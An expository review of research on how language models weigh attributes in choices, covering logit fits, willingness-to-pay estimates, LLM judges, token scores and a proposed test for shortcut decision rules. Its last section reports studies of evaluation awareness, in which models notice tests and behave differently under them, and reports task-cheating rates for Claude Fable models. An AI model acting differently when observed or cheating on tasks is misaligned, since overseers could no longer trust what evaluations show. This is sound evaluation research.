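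Sun and colleagues were mainly interested in a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues about how context affects people. In this theory, someone who sees a purchase as a treat focuses more on quality, and someone who sees it as a practical errand focuses more on price. Sun and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt to suggest one view or the other, for example that the buyer was paying with a gift card or from a checking account. Every model chose the premium version more often after the sentences that suggested a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often.

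The weights on price and quality did not change as the theory predicts. According to the theory, a treat makes the chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence showed both changes, 62% showed only one, and 12% showed the reverse of both. If each sensitivity had gone up or down at random, with equal chance, 25% would have shown both.

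The sentence had its largest effect on the token scores when the model had been undecided without it. A fixed bonus for the premium version would add the same amount everywhere, so the simplest alternative, that the sentence adds such a bonus and leaves the weights alone, doesn't fit either. Whatever the mechanism, a tester can't assume that weights estimated under one wording will hold under another. Reasoning did not reliably help. With it switched on, only the sentence that practically told the model what to focus on produced the predicted pattern in all four Qwen 3 models.

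### Willingness to pay when nothing is traded

Economists often convert the weights of a logit model into money. If *β<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of an attribute and *β*<sub>price</sub> the (negative) weight of one more dollar, the chooser's willingness to pay for the attribute is

$$\text{WTP}_k=-\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

This is the price increase that would exactly cancel the attribute's advantage. The calculation presupposes that some price increase would.

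In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied it to three models acting as travel assistants. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel that differed in price and six other attributes. The table shows the implied values of three of those six attributes, in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to those that Masiero and colleagues estimated for human guests in 2015.

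| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so the largest possible price gap was HK$1,600, and two of Llama's values are above that. In this test, no price difference on its own could have made up for losing club access. The figure of HK$1,874 depends on the model continuing to trade at the same rate beyond the prices tested.

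The problem is more obvious when the prompt describes the user. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the guest was on a business trip, the company was paying for everything and the stay should be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, about 58 times the largest price gap. The model had almost stopped responding to price, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The ratio is undefined if a chooser ignores price entirely, and a very large estimate means only that no price in the test mattered much.

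The opposite happened when the guest was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini took the cheaper room every time, and Reusens and colleagues could not fit a logit model, because making the price weight larger always improved the fit. As that weight grows, the estimated willingness to pay for every other attribute shrinks towards zero. A lexicographic chooser that puts price first would still prefer the view when two rooms cost the same, so these estimates also don't show that the harbour view is worth nothing to Gemini. About a fifth of randomly paired rooms should cost the same, and Gemini's choices in those pairs would show whether it used a second attribute to break ties.

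Of the results here, this one looks most like a shortcut. Prices came in steps of HK$400, and a gap of one step outweighed every combination of view, club access and cancellation terms set against it. The prompt was more or less a request for this behavior, and a weighted sum with a very heavy weight on price would produce the same choices among these rooms. Still, the result shows that one sentence about the user can take a model from trading off seven attributes to deciding by just one.

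Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models but excluded them because the logit model fit their choices poorly, they tended to choose the first option, or they appeared to prefer higher prices. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of prices, but always choosing the first option is itself a shortcut, so the study can't be used to estimate how common trade-offs are among language models in general.

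The values depend on wording even where they look sensible. The prompt described the club in detail, including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without that description, Llama's value for club access dropped from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

### Models that grade text

Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 such judges which answer was better in 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humour. A logit model based on a judge's attribute verdicts predicted about 82% of its overall choices. Each judge's fitted weights were much the same in two halves of the data, but the weights of different judges correlated at only .61 on average.

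The judges mostly agreed about the attributes. Even when two of them picked different winners, they gave the same verdict in 86% of the attribute comparisons in which both were consistent. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had at least 20 clear attribute verdicts in common and agreed on all of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. Unless slips or unlisted attributes explain these disagreements, the judges must differ in their rules or priorities. For example, they might weigh the attributes differently or go through them in different orders.

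The weights don't show which of these explanations is right, and Cao and colleagues point out that their model does not imply that judges combine attributes linearly. They recorded which answer had more of an attribute but not how much more, so their data can't show whether a larger difference has more effect on the choice. Many of the attributes also overlap, such as detail, depth and verbosity, and a regression can shift weight from one to another with little change in its predictions. A judge that can compare two answers on humour when asked may never use humour when choosing between them. Its stated reasons are little help, because judges can leave out cues that affected their choices.

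In another part of the study, Cao and colleagues used the attribute verdicts to predict which answer people or benchmarks had preferred. With the verdicts of Qwen3.5-27B, all 87 attributes gave 74.3% accuracy and the six most heavily weighted attributes gave 73.3%, so a fit with 87 weights does not mean that 87 attributes matter.

### Averages that hide the rule

Some studies report only the average effect of each attribute, which is even weaker evidence of the decision rule because very different rules can produce the same averages. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles whose attributes vary at random, and the analyst calculates how much each attribute raises a profile's chance of being chosen, averaged over everything else.

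Suppose each question offers two drugs, and each drug is either safe or risky and either effective or not. One chooser decides each question on one attribute picked at random, and guesses if the drugs tie on it. Another weighs both attributes equally but picks the worse drug one time in six. For both choosers, safety and effectiveness each raise a drug's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points on average. An analyst can tell the two apart only by looking at how they choose between specific pairs of drugs.

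| Drug A compared with drug B | One attribute at random | Both attributes, with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both | Picks A 100% of the time | Picks A 83% of the time |
| Better on one, tied on the other | 75% | 83% |
| Better on one, worse on the other | 50% | 50% |

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) reran six published political studies with language models in place of the human participants, giving each simulated person the background of a real one. The models often chose each level of an attribute about as frequently as people did, but they were poor at reproducing which complete profiles people chose. Matching averages would therefore not be enough to show that a model makes decisions as people do.

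### The missing comparison

Most of the larger models in these experiments respond to more than one attribute, even when the options differ on the most important one. This is hard to explain by a strict lexicographic rule with a fixed order across questions. Rules with thresholds, rules whose order changes, or mixtures of rules for different products or wordings could still explain it. One attribute sometimes dominated the choices, but mostly after the prompt had named a priority.

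These studies do not directly compare competing decision rules. Their main analyses fit a weighted sum and either compare it with equal weights or more flexible formulas, or make no comparison. A language-model study could compare take-the-best and tallying with the weighted additive rule, as Jagadish and colleagues did for people's choices, and also test a lexicographic semiorder and elimination by aspects.

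This would not require new data for the drug, policy and software problems. Assuming the researchers drew all levels equally often, a weighted sum with Qwen3-14B's weights for policies and a lexicographic rule with the same order of attributes pick different options in 19% of the pairs, or about one in five, compared with one in 40 for the earlier example with four yes/no cues. The researchers also asked each model every version of a question three times, which gives a first estimate of how much of the disagreement with any rule is random.

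## Designing a test for shortcuts in an AI model

Someone designing a new test can plan to compare rules, which these studies don't do, and much of the work is easier with a model than with a person. Tversky took five weeks to ask each of his students about the same pairs of gambles 20 times. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, and if each question goes to a fresh session, earlier answers can't influence later ones. The tester can also change only one word of a question. With some models, the tester can read the token scores, the numbers the model assigns to each possible next word or symbol before it picks one.

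The main difficulty is that models react to wording, option order and other text in the prompt as well as to the options' attributes. Most of the design work goes into separating these effects.

### Token scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that picking a token at random according to the scores has exactly the form of a logit choice model. A language model turns its scores *u* into probabilities with the formula

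$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where *τ*, the temperature, is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The logit model describes a chooser who adds a random shock to each option's utility and takes the option with the highest sum. To show that the two are the same, give each token a shock *τε<sub>i</sub>*, with every *ε* drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below *x* is exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Token *i* wins if every other *ε<sub>j</sub>* is below (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*)/*τ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*. For a given *ε<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of this is the product of the chances for the separate tokens. Averaging over all values of *ε<sub>i</sub>*, with *t* = *e*<sup>−*ε<sub>i</sub>*</sup>, gives

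$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt=\frac{1}{K},\qquad K=\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

which is the first formula rearranged.

The economist Daniel McFadden set out this model in 1972 for human choices, where the analyst has to infer the utilities. In a language model, the utilities are the scores for each option, which the analyst can read directly. If option A's score is 1 point above B's at a temperature of 1, the model picks A 73% of the time. Estimating that probability from 20 sampled answers would give a standard error of 10 percentage points, while reading the scores once gives the exact probability.

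The scores show how strongly the model prefers A on that prompt, but not how it combined the attributes. The proof holds for any scores. A model that always gave the safer drug 5 points and the other drug 0 would pick the safer one 99.3% of the time and fit the logit form perfectly, without using any other attribute. The scores also depend on the whole prompt, including the other options and their order, whereas an option's utility in an ordinary logit model depends only on the option itself. The test should therefore check whether token scores behave like stable utilities.

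### Six consistency tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested this with choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). Each model had to answer with a single letter. They read the scores of seven open-weight models directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they relied mostly on repeated answers, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, unlike Google's, did not provide token probabilities.

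They presented pairs in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps, which cancels the effect of order. Suppose a model favours portfolio X over Y by 1 point and whichever comes first by 1.4 points. The first option then leads by 2.4 points when it is X and by 0.4 when it is Y, so the model picks the first option both times. Half the difference between these leads is 1 point, which is the model's preference for X.

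Each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the table shows the lowest and highest among the 12 models.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the permitted answers | .758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | .000 | .836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to win | 1.000 | 1.000 |
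| Transitivity | Choices between pairs do not form a cycle | .857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio improves in steps, the preference crosses over | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | .122 | .920 |

The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were available. The low independence scores need careful interpretation because the measure is biased against decisive models. If an extra option shifts every model's preferences by the same proportion, the model with the largest score gaps gets the worst result. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score and by far the largest gaps, while Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score and the smallest gaps. The reflexivity measure has the same problem, which may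 partly explain why models that did badly on one test tended to do badly on the other.

None of the six tests checks for trade-offs, so a model that always took the higher return could pass them all. Such a model has a lexicographic preference, the textbook example of a discontinuous preference, but it can still pass the continuity test because a sudden jump from one portfolio to the other counts as a crossing.

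The evidence for trade-offs comes from a formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted to the choices:

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

Here *μ* is the return, *σ* the standard deviation and *β* the aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive *β*, from about .003 to .011. By this formula, Qwen 3 14B should choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral 3 8B should choose the 6% return.

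On pairs selected for large differences in return and risk, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps. On random pairs from the same range, it explained 48% to 71%. The drop is partly due to smaller differences between the options in random pairs. But these scores contain no sampling noise, so the unexplained variation is a failure of the formula, whereas an analyst studying human choices could have attributed it to slips. Buchanan and Foster did not fit a lexicographic semiorder or any other shortcut for comparison.

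They also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula, one with a *β* of .0001 and the other with .0045, then estimated *β* from pairs that the models had not seen in training. The estimates, .000087 and .00456, were close to the targets but off by more than the reported standard errors allow. Someone testing for shortcuts could similarly train one small model to choose lexicographically and another to use a weighted sum, then check that the planned test distinguishes them.

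### A worked design

This illustrative design borrows four attributes, each with three levels (low, medium and high), from *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. The attributes, in order of importance, are safety, efficacy, durability and convenience. Drug A has medium safety and is low on everything else. Drug B's safety stays low while the tester improves its other three attributes in six steps. The weighted sum uses weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order.

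| Step | B's lead in efficacy, durability and convenience | Points for A's lead | Points for B's leads | Weighted sum picks | Lexicographic rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | A | A |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 5 | B | A |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | B | A |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 9 | B | A |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 11 | B | A |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 12 | B | A |

The weighted sum flips to B at the second step. A lexicographic chooser never flips. A model that stays with A at step 6 lets the smallest possible lead in safety beat the largest possible leads on everything else, so no other pair on this scale could make it give up safety for the rest. (A weighted sum with steep enough weights, such as 27, 9, 3 and 1, would also pick A every time.)

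The tester should then repeat the series with A's safety raised to high, which doubles its lead. This distinguishes rules that can produce the same choices in the first series.

| Rule | A leads by one level in safety | A leads by two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (4, 3, 2, 1) | Flips at step 2 | Flips at step 4 |
| Tallying | Guesses at step 1, then B | Same |
| Lexicographic, safety first | Always A | Always A |
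| Semiorder that ignores one-level gaps in safety | Always B | Always A |
| Insists on high efficacy, otherwise goes by safety | Flips at step 4 | Flips at step 4 |

A third series, in which both options are equally safe, checks, as a control, whether the model uses the other attributes at all. If the model's top attribute is unknown, the tester has to repeat the test with each attribute in place of safety. For a longer list of candidate rules, an automatic method like Jekel and colleagues' can select the pairs.

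Token scores can reveal an attribute's influence even when it doesn't change the choice. Under the weights 27, 9, 3 and 1, A's lead over the six steps is 18, 15, 14, 5, 2 and 1 points. If the token scores follow these leads, the log-odds of A fall at every step even though the model always picks A. If the model ignores everything but safety, the log-odds stay flat. Falling log-odds show that the other attributes have some influence, but not that the model adds them up. Safety might determine the choice while the other attributes only affect how confident the model is, as seems to happen in some people whose choices fit take-the-best.

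### Sixty wordings or sixty repeats

Suppose the tester writes 60 versions of the step 6 question, and the model picks A in every one. A model that picked B in 5% of such versions would get through 60 of them without a flip with probability

$$.95^{60}\approx .046$$

The tester can conclude with the usual 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 versions.

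The calculation assumes that the versions are independent draws from the wordings the tester cares about, so sixty light paraphrases of one template don't qualify. The versions should differ in who is asking, how the request describes the drugs, and how much other text surrounds them. Ideally, several people would write them.

Asking one version 60 times provides much weaker evidence than asking 60 different wordings once each. If a model always flips on one wording in ten and never on the others, a tester who uses 60 independent wordings has only a 0.2% chance (.9<sup>60</sup>) of seeing no flip. A tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 60 times has a 90% chance of seeing no flip. At a temperature of zero, the repeats are the same calculation and add almost no information.

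Models' answers depend heavily on the particular prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had 15 models judge which of two texts was better, then changed details such as the order of the texts or their tone. Eight were typed decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each permitted answer, and seven were language models. The prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether a verdict flipped. The typed decision models and current language models tended to flip on the same prompts.

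Repeats are still useful for measuring noise. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after an edit. One of their models, Solar Decide, changed about one in ten of its verdicts on pairs of everyday answers when it got the same prompt again. If a few scattered verdicts flip among the 60 versions, the tester needs this kind of repeat-change rate, and an error model, to judge whether the flips are random errors.

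### Controls

Every question should appear in both orders, with the labels balanced too, because position matters most on the questions that a test for shortcuts depends on. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same position after the options swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects, but it happened in 14% of pairs with a trade-off and 42% of pairs designed to be about equally attractive. A tester also can't measure the position effect once and subtract it everywhere, because it can change direction. Qwen 3 8B leaned towards the first option on one selection of pairs and towards the second on another.

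Newer language models may need this control less. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, the prompt told every model to ignore the order of the texts. For the 2026 language models, swapping the texts changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. For the typed decision models, the difference was up to 24.

Wording can change how much weight a model gives each factor. When Buchanan and Foster replaced full sentences with a compact list, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated aversion to risk fell by a factor of about 60, from .0091 to .00015. A tester who had used only the list would have concluded that risk hardly affects the model's choices.

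Adding an irrelevant attribute, such as the colour of the packaging, lets the tester measure how much of an effect comes merely from changing the text. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a note that one of the assistants was a software engineer changed about 4 in 100 of a typical typed decision model's verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the same question was repeated. If a better success rate changes no more choices than a new packaging colour does, the tester has no evidence that the model uses success rates. The irrelevant detail should appear on each option in turn, because it may make a model either more or less likely to choose that option.

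Besides drugs, the test should cover subjects that are unlikely to be in the training data in this form, such as invented irrigation pumps. A model may have learned from published examples what a sensible answer about drugs looks like, and it may use different rules for different products.

Answers with and without written reasoning need separate tests. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, the preference for a position got stronger in all four and changed direction in one. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Token scores are also less informative after reasoning, because the reasoning has usually already determined the answer, so the tester has to sample the whole response many times.

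Questions about the model's priorities belong in a separate session. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it afterwards without being told to. A model choosing between drugs may choose more cautiously because it has just rated the importance of safety.

Finally, the tester should fix and record the exact version of the model. Buchanan and Foster list most versions with a date or release number, but they accessed Gemini under a name ending in "latest". Anyone who repeats the test under that name may get a different model.

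The design uses 60 wordings, six steps, three safety gaps, both orders, and answers with and without reasoning, for a total of 4,320 questions per subject. This is affordable for most models, since the far larger test of Jev cost only about $7.

### From the test to actual use

A model can pass every control and still behave differently in use, because it may recognise the test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, indicate that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models is better at noticing tests, and that the more capable ones more easily spot made-up data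 or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Such a model would probably also recognise a long run of drug comparisons with neatly graded attributes as a test.

A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its choice. In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about the size or direction of the effect.

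Surprisingly, models can behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones, yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

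The models' behavior depended heavily on what they thought the test was measuring. They respected the warning in 61% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The drug model might take the questions for a test of caution and pick the safer drug all 60 times. The tester would then report a shortcut that patients' actual requests might never trigger.

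One easy check is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its choices change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If such a line moves the drug model's flip point, the test result depends on what the model believes about its situation. If the line changes nothing, being tested may not affect the model's choices, or the model may have suspected a test all along.

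Testers can get better evidence by taking questions that users have actually asked, changing one attribute of one option, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Kocielnik and colleagues' results are a reason to take these questions from several kinds of use. Across separate sessions, their models' behaviour repeated almost perfectly in a task on implicit bias, partly in one on honesty, and not at all in one on giving in to others' opinions. However, according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise simulations based on real conversations if the simulated responses of software tools are inconsistent. A request that already contains all the facts about both drugs avoids this particular problem, because the tester doesn't have to simulate any tools.
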